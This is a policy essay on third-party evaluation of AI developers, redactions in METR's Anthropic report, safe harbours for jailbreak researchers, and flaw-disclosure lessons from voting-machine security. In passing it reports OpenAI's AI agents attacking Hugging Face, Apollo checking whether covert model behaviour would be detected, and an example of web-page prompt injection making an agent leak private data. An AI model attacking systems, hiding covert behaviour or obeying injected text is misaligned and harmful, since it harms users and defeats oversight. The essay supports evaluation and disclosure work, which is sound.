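METR could also compare the private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the public one. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two, but its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

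The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but many readers would have pictured a much lower number. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out. Anthropic could have removed the comparison because it drew on non-public figures, but chose not to. That is some evidence that the company used its redaction right to protect secrets rather than to avoid embarrassment.

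### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic would continue to assess.

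Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter under the same title and made a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that wanting to keep information from competitors doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that reads it in private. Anthropic may fear a leak, but White's letter did not mention that risk. Byrne's remark about competition is less fair, because Anthropic has called for AI companies to slow down, and publishing details that help its rivals go faster would work against that.

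The exchange also shows why METR's right to disclose the redactions matters. Byrne could ask for the missing evidence because METR was free to report that it was missing.

### OpenAI's terms with Apollo

Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. One will cover what training encouraged the models to do, and the other will cover OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and whether anyone would detect covert behaviour. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

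OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", in Apollo's words as quoted by Mowshowitz. This rule is sensible but would be hard to enforce, because the most damaging findings about a company usually rest on confidential records, and OpenAI will nearly always be able to cite confidentiality instead. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is probably more useful, since Apollo can use it without proving OpenAI's motives.

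The terms are stricter about information from discussions with employees, which Apollo cannot publish unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a weekend to finish a training run. If Apollo has the system's logs, it can find the gap and report it. If OpenAI did not include the logs in the records it selected, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

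OpenAI has a fair argument for such a clause, because the engineer might have misremembered and people can hold the company to a formal statement later. But a request for attestation reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked about the monitoring system. If only three engineers knew about that weekend, the company could soon guess who it was.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI employees recently had reason to worry about this. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

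Korbak said the organisation in his case was METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

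OpenAI disputed this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It called their conduct a breach of trust but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Neither side has made public exactly what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real leak or ordinary cooperation with an evaluator it had invited. A developer must be able to discipline staff who give away secrets, even when an evaluator is present. But employees deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator's questions do not know what they are allowed to share either. The three researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from speaking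 freely.

Voting researchers had a similar problem with their sources. Police in India, for example, pressed Hari Prasad to say who had lent him a voting machine. Embedded evaluators depend on insiders even more, because a researcher who has borrowed a machine can examine it without further help.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, before METR's assessment appeared and before OpenAI signed with Apollo. Several of its conditions concern publication:

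- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Companies limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators describe their methods, their access and the terms they work under.
- Evaluators may release findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. The company may use it only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
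- Evaluators can take their concerns straight to the company's board.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.

The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, so some would benefit from better terms. They also include people with less at stake, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

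The letter's list of permitted redactions is much narrower than "any non-public information", but it might have made little difference in November. Anthropic could have argued that its methods for developing models faster are intellectual property of critical importance, and the letter has no procedure for testing that claim. The letter also limits how long a company can spend on redactions, but not how long the redacted material stays secret.

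The letter also asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but its retaliation clause protects only evaluators. After the dismissals at OpenAI, that looks like a serious omission.

The signatories wanted companies and governments to standardise and enforce conditions like these. They cited as an example AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations that Transluce, METR and SecureBio had begun to use. They said far more work was needed.

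### How the AI terms compare with the voting terms

The table sets the two AI agreements and the Forum's proposal beside the main voting arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who could delay, and how long | Who could remove material | Could evaluators reveal the limits? | Who settled disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California review, 2007 | The state; a matter of weeks | The state, for details useful to attackers | Yes; they complained of late documents | Secretary of state |
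| New Jersey court order, 2008 | The judge; about six weeks | The judge | Yes, the delay | The judge |
| Georgia court order, 2020–2023 | The judge; nearly two years | The judge, at the researchers' suggestion | Yes, that a sealed report existed | The judge |
| Swiss Post agreement, 2019 | The system's owners; 45 days from the last exchange | Nobody, for code that the law made public | Unclear | Unclear |
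| New South Wales deed, early 2019 | The commission; up to five years | The commission, for source code | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | No long delay; METR published a week after its access ended | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Unclear; no report yet | OpenAI, for confidential information | Yes, including refused attestations | Unclear |
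| Forum letter, 2026 | The company, for a limited time | The company, for five kinds of interest | Yes | Not specified |

In California and Georgia, officials and researchers removed details that could help an attacker, but most of the evidence was still published. Most of the best evidence about Anthropic went unpublished because the company removed details that could help a competitor. The outcomes differed partly because voting researchers could usually explain a flaw without printing the vendor's code, while METR was studying how a company works and its evidence consisted of the company's secrets.

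### Which clauses matter most?

The most important clause specifies who settles a dispute over a redaction. The Georgia judge kept Halderman's report under seal for far too long, but she could weigh the case for secrecy against the case for publication and end the secrecy once the reason for it had gone. No one has comparable power over METR's missing evidence. In two years the material may be of little use to competitors, but Anthropic would still be under no outside pressure to release it.

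A court, a regulator, or an expert whom both sides accepted could read the full report and rule on each redaction. An outside decision-maker might well have agreed with many of Anthropic's redactions, and readers would then have had a better reason to accept them than Anthropic's word.

The next issue is the evaluator's right to reveal that a restriction exists. The AI agreements handle this better than the contracts that once kept American voting laboratories' work secret. METR told readers at the top of its report that most of the best evidence was missing. A company loses very little by allowing this kind of disclosure, and refusing would invite suspicion that it had something to hide.

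OpenAI's attestation clause matters more than it would if the agreement gave Apollo broader access. An evaluator with full access to the company's records could usually confirm an employee's account without asking for a formal statement. Apollo has only selected records, so OpenAI can affect both what Apollo hears and what it can prove.

Delay has mattered less so far, although it would do more harm in AI than it did in voting. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace holds, AI would advance as much during a seal as long as Georgia's as it would have in nearly four years at the earlier rate, and hardly anyone would still be using the models the report described.

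### Would developers refuse access without confidentiality?

Developers could reply that they would never give evaluators access without strict confidentiality, and that a redacted report is better than none. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them, writing that "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it".

The reply has some force because access is voluntary. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR even under the agreement. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company had also declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The redacted report was also still valuable, because without METR's access the public would not have had an independent estimate that took unreleased models into account.

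But the reply justifies only as much secrecy as developers need to cooperate, and nobody knows how much that is. Anthropic has tolerated a good deal of criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion on automated research. Among other problems, METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its size and how it framed its questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

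The reply also confuses keeping a report from the public with keeping it from everyone. In Georgia the court let Halderman give his sealed report to CISA, which confirmed the flaws and warned other states while the details stayed confidential. Byrne has asked Anthropic for something similar. Giving the committee a copy on those terms would reveal nothing to competitors unless someone on the committee leaked it. But a parliamentary committee probably has less technical expertise than CISA, so a government AI institute might make better use of the full report.

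Technical methods may eventually reduce the conflict. *Position* (2025) explores how cryptography and specialised hardware could let evaluators and model owners protect their secrets from each other. The Swiss shuffle proof was meant to let anyone check a count without seeing who cast which vote. Similarly, a company might one day prove that a published growth rate follows from benchmark scores it keeps hidden. Such a proof would not help with the parts of METR's report that rest on interviews and judgement.

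California's review of voting machines is the best evidence that companies can protect their code without controlling what reviewers publish. The reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements covering the vendors' code, but Debra Bowen decided what to publish from their reports. The vendors had to accept this because she could ban their machines.

No official has used that kind of power over METR's evidence. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would not require Anthropic's consent, but it might produce less information than METR's arrangement did. METR also had time with researchers who could explain the numbers, and people questioned under legal compulsion tend to volunteer very little.

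## What protects people who test AI models uninvited?

Anyone can open an account with an AI developer and start testing, without first negotiating terms the way METR and Apollo did. For protection, these testers depend mostly on developers' voluntary promises. Anthropic, for example, promises not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but the promise doesn't cover attempts to make a model give harmful answers. A promise not to sue also does little to help a researcher whose account the developer has closed.

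### Closing an account instead of suing

An AI developer can close a tester's account, as the Copyright Office noted when it refused an exemption for AI research, whereas a voting vendor cannot switch off a machine that a researcher has bought. In early 2024 many common research methods gave developers grounds to close an account, because the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others prohibited them, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. These methods included jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The paper found an appeals process at only three of the seven developers it examined. A suspended researcher could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening a new account was difficult because companies also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

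The best-known early case involved Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist, and the scientist Gary Marcus reported in January 2024 that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The company warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause was worded to target infringers, but it could also affect researchers, who can hardly show that a generator copies protected images without getting it to produce some.

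Southen co-wrote the paper, so the account comes from an interested party. The paper also reports suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but it omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were fair.

OpenAI also worried researchers in February 2024, when it asked a court to dismiss claims in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit and alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. The newspaper was OpenAI's opponent in court rather than a neutral evaluator, but a researcher who used similar prompts could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would call that hacking too.

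A suspension in October 2026 is better documented. A security researcher known online as log4j used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to study the software in their own Samsung television. OpenAI closed the account for "cyber abuse" on 23 October, two days after log4j published the work, and the researcher lost about $500 of credit. OpenAI apologised and restored the account on 3 November, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

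Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that other users had similar trouble. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering. These users were doing research with a model rather than studying the model itself, but their experience is still relevant because someone testing a model's safeguards sends prompts that look at least as suspicious. OpenAI corrected its mistake in 11 days, after a public outcry, but a student with no following might have waited longer.

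### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors proposed in March 2024 that developers promise a legal safe harbour, to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, to protect their accounts. Both would cover tests for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation, whereas existing safe harbours mainly covered conventional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts.

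Under the proposed legal promise, a developer would not sue researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any conflicting terms of service, bring no claim under section 1201 and treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If somebody else sued, the developer would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. The most important condition, according to the proposal, is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this.

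The technical promise was weaker, since developers would only have to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. They could not restrict research on the grounds that its results might hurt the company, and they would have to reinstate anyone they had penalised by mistake.

Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to tell researchers from other users:

- **Approval in advance:** Universities, non-profits or a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers would decide who gets access. Each organisation would answer for misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan had played a similar part in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data.
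- **Appeal afterwards:** A researcher who lost an account could ask for a review under published criteria, ideally by independent reviewers.

The authors saw that advance approval could fail if developers worked with only a few organisations or left out their critics. Developers would then still be choosing their own examiners, though less directly.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covered, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. They could not disrupt the service or deliberately use other people's data. A researcher who came across such data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

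The evidence that researchers needed this protection came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers chose milder subjects to avoid trouble, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. The authors acknowledged that their sample left out people who had been too worried to start. That omission would make the problem look smaller than it was, although the people who took part stood to gain from a safe harbour.

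Three of the researchers behind the idea took it to American policymakers that June. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that companies were "implicitly threatening to ban" people who exposed safety flaws. "Implicitly" is fair, because the documented cases are suspensions and broad terms of service, and none is as direct as Sequoia's email to the Princeton professors.

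### What developers have promised since

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors still found it unclear exactly which activities were protected. Other developers did not adopt anything as broad as the proposal. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

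Anthropic's legal promise still mainly covers conventional security research. In the policy it published in May 2026 for its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report flaws, Anthropic says it will not take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. The programme excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model. Anthropic invites people to email it about safety problems, including jailbreaks, but does not clearly extend the legal promise to people who do so. It still decides who has acted in good faith, "in our sole determination", and does not commit in the policy to keeping a researcher's account open.

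OpenAI's newest programme, launched in March, pays for reports of flaws that could lead to abuse or harm even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One example is text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, and researchers can apply to join. The announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or account suspensions.

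Both companies have a reasonable case for not paying for every jailbreak. OpenAI gives the example of a prompt that makes a model use rude language or repeat facts anyone could find with a search engine. But a company can refuse to pay for a finding and still promise not to punish the person who reports it.

### HackerOne's standard text

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, so companies that use its platform no longer have to write their own. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from terms that would interfere with it. The company also agrees not to sue the researcher or report them to others, even if they bypassed technical safeguards.

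The text covers any "unintended outcome" of an AI system, so a study of racial bias would qualify. It gives less protection to people who withhold their findings until they are paid, or who copy a system to build a competing product. HackerOne tells companies that they should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively.

HackerOne includes its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version does not change which systems a company's programme covers, so a developer could display HackerOne's badge and still exclude some of its products. The exemption from the terms of service removes the usual reason for suspending a researcher's account, but the safe harbour provides no appeal if an automated system closes the account anyway.

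### The European Code's ban on retaliation

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. The promise covers legal retaliation, such as lawsuits, and technical retaliation, which would include closing an evaluator's account. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure.

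This promise is part of the Code's rules on monitoring models after release, under which developers admit evaluators according to published criteria. A person testing through an ordinary account therefore probably cannot rely on it, and the Code is also voluntary.

The table compares these promises with the 2024 proposal.

| | Covers safety testing, such as jailbreaks? | Promise not to sue | Protection for accounts | Who judges good faith |
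|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, with appeals and reinstatement | Not the company alone |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Jailbreaks are outside the programme | Yes, for security research | None stated | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2026 | Academic safety research since 2024; jailbreaks are outside the 2026 public programme | Yes, in 2024 | None in the 2026 announcement | Unclear |
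| HackerOne text, 2026 | Yes, on systems the adopter includes | Yes | Partial; waives terms but offers no appeal | Not the company alone |
| EU Code, 2025 | Yes, for evaluators the developer admits | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

### Could misusers pose as researchers?

Supporters of a safe harbour say it protects people according to what they did, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. A criminal could ask a model for help writing malware and call the work research, but anyone who used the malware, or never reported the flaw they found, would lose the protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise recommends protection against both lawsuits and suspensions only for people who can show that they met specified conditions. It adds that developers could offer this by contract before any legislature acts.

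This answer is good for lawsuits, because a promise not to sue honest researchers gives a criminal nothing. It is less convincing for blocking accounts, because a developer has to decide while the user is still asking questions, and it cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen if it later finds bad faith. Approval in advance makes more sense for the most dangerous subjects. For other subjects, a quick appeal would be better, because requiring approval would exclude too many people, such as independent artists and pseudonymous researchers who may have no university to vouch for them.

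The other main objection is that a developer can give up only its own claims. Longpre and colleagues accepted that their legal safe harbour would cover civil liability but not criminal charges. In some countries it can be a crime to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them. HackerOne also warns that its text does not bind third parties. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, for example, the bank can permit tests of its own chatbot but not of the model underneath.

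Governments would have to fill this gap. The proposal suggested a statement for AI testing like the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. Even without one, a developer's promise may give researchers some protection from prosecution, because a hacking charge would be harder to bring if the owner of the computers had authorised the research in writing.

### What invited testing leaves out

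When developers invite outsiders to test their models, they usually choose the question. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics, and was particularly interested in those that could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. OpenAI commissions work from a network of vetted testers, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. These programmes are worthwhile, but a developer is unlikely to pay someone to find out whether its product copies films, a question Southen and Marcus studied without being asked.

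Invitations also limit the number and variety of testers. Outside researchers have found that customers can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's own paid service, and that safeguards can fail in languages with little training data. A team of six at a developer's office may be excellent at reading internal records but is unlikely to include speakers of dozens of less common languages.

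Letting developers choose their testers causes a further problem. According to the 2024 proposal, researchers said that knowing OpenAI employees seemed to improve a person's chances of getting into its programmes, and that some applicants never received a reply. The proposal acknowledges that companies might have had too few staff to process applications. The EU Code asks that invited evaluators have relevant academic or professional expertise, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). That requirement is sensible for testing biological risks, but it would exclude many of the people who find problems by using a product every day.

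Researcher access programmes have not removed these limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, in July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each giving safety researchers free use of their models, typically worth up to $1,000, but their standard usage policies still applied. The programmes therefore subsidised research without giving researchers any extra permission to do it. The Institute found no such programme at Meta or xAI.

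A safe harbour would not give uninvited testers the internal records or reasoning traces that some invited evaluators see. Researchers who want to look inside a model can download one with public weights, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that millions of people use.

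## How should flaws be reported and made public?

A researcher who finds a flaw should first tell whoever can fix it, then publish on a set date whether or not a fix is ready. Switzerland's internet voting rules have followed this approach since 2019. The code stays public, people can earn money for finding flaws, and the results go in a public log. AI developers also accept reports of flaws, but mostly each company takes them separately, even though the same flaw often affects several companies' models.

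### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately and waits a set period before publishing. The wait gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. A researcher who cannot reach the vendor, or does not trust it, can go through a coordinator. Halderman and Teague did this in 2015 when they reported the iVote flaw to CERT Australia.

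The time limit for keeping a flaw private usually runs from the researcher's first contact with the vendor. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed on reports of software flaws since the late 1980s, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not there is a patch. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix and usually allows another 30 for people to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, it cuts the 90 days to seven.

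The contract that Swiss Post offered researchers in 2019 required them to wait 45 days after the last exchange about a flaw before publishing it. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on 1 March. If the 45 days ran from the report, the researcher could publish on 15 April. Under Swiss Post's terms, a question from the vendor on 10 April moves the date to 25 May, and another on 20 May moves it to 4 July, 125 days after the report. The vendor may have asked both questions in good faith, but it can delay publication without asking for a delay, and the researcher has an incentive not to answer. With a fixed date, a vendor that needs longer must ask for an extension and give a reason.

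A policy also has to set whether the waiting period before publication ends when a fix exists or when customers have installed it. For voting machines the gap can be years, as Georgia's uninstalled update showed. A researcher who waited for every customer to install the fix would have delayed telling everyone else about the flaw until the slowest customer was done.

### If the vendor disagrees, or an election is days away

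Vendors often deny that a flaw matters. The New South Wales commission did the same in March 2019, and almost eight months passed before Teague showed that it was wrong. A neutral party with access to the system can settle such a dispute much faster, as CISA did for the Georgia findings. If nobody can do this in time, the researcher should publish on the agreed date, since a vendor that calls a flaw harmless cannot easily argue that describing it is dangerous. The vendor should publish its reply.

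An approaching election makes the choice harder, because publication may help an attacker when officials have no time to respond. The right choice depends on what people could still do with the information. Officials may be able to patch a server overnight or plan a larger hand count, and voters may be able to choose a paper ballot. In those cases there is a good argument for announcing at once that a flaw exists but keeping the method private until the polls close. Project Zero has done something similar since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so and names the product, but gives no technical details.

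Keeping all flaws secret until after the vote avoids alarm, but if one comes out later, the losing side can truthfully say that officials knew about it and kept quiet. Officials tend to underrate this risk.

### Switzerland's rules since 2019

In June 2019 the Swiss government told the Federal Chancellery to redesign the internet voting trials. Swiss Post and the canton of Geneva, which ran the only two systems, withdrew them around the same time. The Chancellery began by consulting 23 outside experts, most of them from technical fields (Federal Chancellery, *Dialog with Experts 2020*, 2020). The pandemic forced it to replace the planned workshops with moderated written exchanges (Swiss Confederation, *E-voting*, 2020). The new rules took effect on 1 July 2022.

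*Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), the Federal Chancellery's official commentary on the new rules, plainly explains why the old ones failed. Cantons or the system's operator used to commission the certification, and the certifiers missed significant flaws that outsiders found once the code was public. The Chancellery now commissions most of the reviews itself, much as David Wagner proposed for the American laboratories.

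The ordinance that the Federal Chancellery (2022) issued also says what the public must be able to see:

- the source code, with evidence that the programs in use came from it
- instructions that let an expert compile and run the system on their own computers
- documents on how the operator develops, runs and secures the system
- descriptions of known flaws

The exceptions are narrow. Cantons need not publish widely used components from other companies, such as operating systems, or material they could justify withholding under freedom of information or data protection law. Even then, under the commentary, they should consider publishing a redacted version or a summary before withholding the material entirely.

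The operator may ask researchers to report flaws immediately and to wait for a set period before publishing. But according to the text on droit-bilingue.ch, it can take legal action over a breach of its conditions only if the person uses the code commercially or in a live system, and the conditions must state this limit. Swiss Post therefore cannot sue a researcher just for publishing early. It now has to persuade researchers to wait, mainly by fixing flaws quickly and paying the people who report them.

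The canton must also name a body to receive reports. Under the article on public involvement in the Federal Chancellery's ordinance, that body must assess each report, tell the sender what it decided and publish the answer, and the canton must ensure that people who report useful security findings are paid. These rules prevent vendors from quietly ignoring reports, which researchers in other countries often complain that vendors do.

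Finally, the rules limit the damage an undiscovered flaw could do. No more than 30 per cent of a canton's voters and 10 per cent of the national electorate may vote online, not counting citizens abroad and people whose disabilities prevent them from voting secretly without help.

### What the reports and reviews have found

Swiss Post says it pays between €100 and €230,000 for a confirmed flaw, depending on how serious it is. The programme began in 2021 for invited specialists and opened to everyone that September. Since 2022, Swiss Post has also held a public intrusion test every year, in which anyone may attack a copy of its voting system.

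| | Reports | Rated high | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private programme, 2021 | 39, of which nine confirmed | Not stated | €49,450 |
| Running total, June 2024 | 344 | 5 | €193,950 |
| Running total, March 2026 | 1,108 | 6 | €244,900 |
| Intrusion test, July 2026 | 85, of which six confirmed | 1 | About CHF 38,000 |

The running totals come from Swiss Post (2024) and the Federal Chancellery's *Risikobeurteilung Vote électronique der Bundeskanzlei 2026-2* (2026), a risk assessment. If both count the same programme, people sent 764 reports in those 21 months and only one described a high-severity flaw. Swiss Post's average payment per report fell from about €560 to about €67, probably both because the worst flaws are gone and because many newcomers are sending weak reports. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists €4,500 in rewards, along with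 84 rejected reports and 14 still under review, all of which someone has to read.

Nobody has yet reported a critical flaw, the highest category, in Swiss Post's voting system, and nobody has broken into it during a public test. Dauner (2026) wrote for Swiss Post in *Hacker test passed* that people connected from 5,479 internet addresses in 107 countries during this July's test, and that 20 selected testers could examine the system in more depth. The one high-severity finding could have taken the voting server offline but did not endanger votes already cast. The public log is important because Swiss Post grades the findings itself and has an interest in low grades. Any cryptographer who thinks a flaw deserved a higher rating can look it up and say so.

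The state's reviewers have identified kinds of problems that bounty hunters rarely find. Their first reports, in 2022, found flaws in the cryptographic protocol and criticised the security documentation but praised the source code, Swissinfo reported. A later team visited the people who run the system. Votes pass through four separate control components, and the design can expose tampering as long as at least one of them is uncompromised. The Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* records that all six members of the operating team had access to all four. One dishonest employee might therefore have been able to corrupt every component, a risk that reading the code would not have revealed. Swiss Post introduced a new procedure less than three weeks after the visit.

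These reviews also have a better timetable than California's examiners had. One team received its assignment in December 2024, with a schedule of software releases and deadlines for all of 2025, according to its report for the Federal Chancellery (2026). A full review must take place every two to three years, and reviewers examine significant changes in between. The weak point is a shortage of qualified independent experts, which the Chancellery lists among five risks that it watches especially closely.

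The bounties are a small part of the cost. In 2022 the Chancellery expected the first stage of the redesign to cost the cantons CHF 1.2–1.5 million and the federal government about CHF 1.25 million. The independent reviews were among the main expenses. It expected later measures to cost the cantons another CHF 3.4–4.1 million and add roughly CHF 1 million a year to their running costs. About 55,000 people, just under 1 per cent of the electorate, received online voting papers for the vote of November 2025, so the extra running cost alone would be about 18 francs a year per person. That is expensive for a voting trial, though most of the work would cost the same if ten times as many people used the system.

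### The uncounted votes in Basel

Swiss Post's new system ran in nine federal votes from June 2023 with no reported incident that endangered votes. In the tenth, on 8 March 2026, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt the electronic ballot box. Kanton Basel-Stadt's official result, *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), notes that 2,048 electronic votes were unreadable and did not count.

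The cause was a glitch involving a USB stick, Swissinfo reported, and the public prosecutor opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud. Basel-Stadt suspended its trials until the end of the year. Its government accepted on 17 March that it had violated the political rights of a voter living in France who had complained. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that she also wanted a finding on whether the canton's chancellery had breached its duty of care, but that the Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible because she had already won what she first asked for.

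The system's mathematical proofs can show that someone altered votes, but they cannot recover votes that nobody can decrypt. Outsiders studying the code were also unlikely to predict this failure, which happened while officials were handling the equipment. *Incident de Bale Ville examen des processus et definition de mesures* (Canton of Neuchâtel, 2026) reports that in September, six months after the failure, the other cantons had reviewed their own decryption procedures but were still waiting for the external analysis that Basel-Stadt had commissioned. That is far longer than vendors usually ask researchers to keep quiet, and officials who investigate their own failures ought to have a deadline too.

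Other cantons went ahead with online voting without waiting for the analysis. Lucerne resumed it in September and Neuchâtel in November, and five cantons offered it on 29 November. Graubünden plans to extend it from 28 of its communes to 48 in February 2027.

### The American route

The United States has no single public log like Swiss Post's. A researcher can report a voting machine flaw to the vendor or to CISA, which can confirm it and issue an advisory. CISA took about four months to do this with Halderman's findings. It could not make any state install the fix, which first needed federal certification.

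The vendors became somewhat more open after their dispute with the DEF CON organisers. ES&S adopted a public policy for receiving flaw reports in August 2020. In September 2023, ES&S, Hart InterCivic and Unisyn brought current equipment to the first Election Security Research Forum, run by the industry body IT-ISAC. Vetted researchers tested the equipment and agreed to follow coordinated disclosure. Using current equipment answered the old complaint that outsiders only attacked obsolete machines. But no law requires the vendors to take part.

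The federal role has weakened since. In early 2025 CISA cut its election security staff and stopped funding the centre through which local election offices shared warnings about threats. The EAC still certifies systems, and the Voting Village still meets every summer. The government has also handled its own findings in a way officials would have called irresponsible in an academic, since the vendor says it never received Mojave's 2025 report on its machines.

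### When one flaw affects several AI developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and more than 30 colleagues, proposes a system for disclosing flaws in AI. The paper uses "flaw" broadly, to include safety problems and discrimination as well as security bugs. Outsiders who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell, so they email a single developer, post it on social media or keep it to themselves.

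The paper recommends a standard report form, which would record the model and version, what went wrong, who might be harmed and how to reproduce the problem. These details matter more for AI than for a voting machine because a developer can change a hosted model overnight and the same prompt can produce different answers. A screenshot is therefore weak evidence, and a good report gives the number of attempts and how many of them produced the failure.

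It also calls for developers to run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and for a shared coordination centre. Developers train their models in similar ways, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's. Companies that build products on those models are exposed too, and the researcher may not know they exist. A centre would receive one report and send it to everyone affected.

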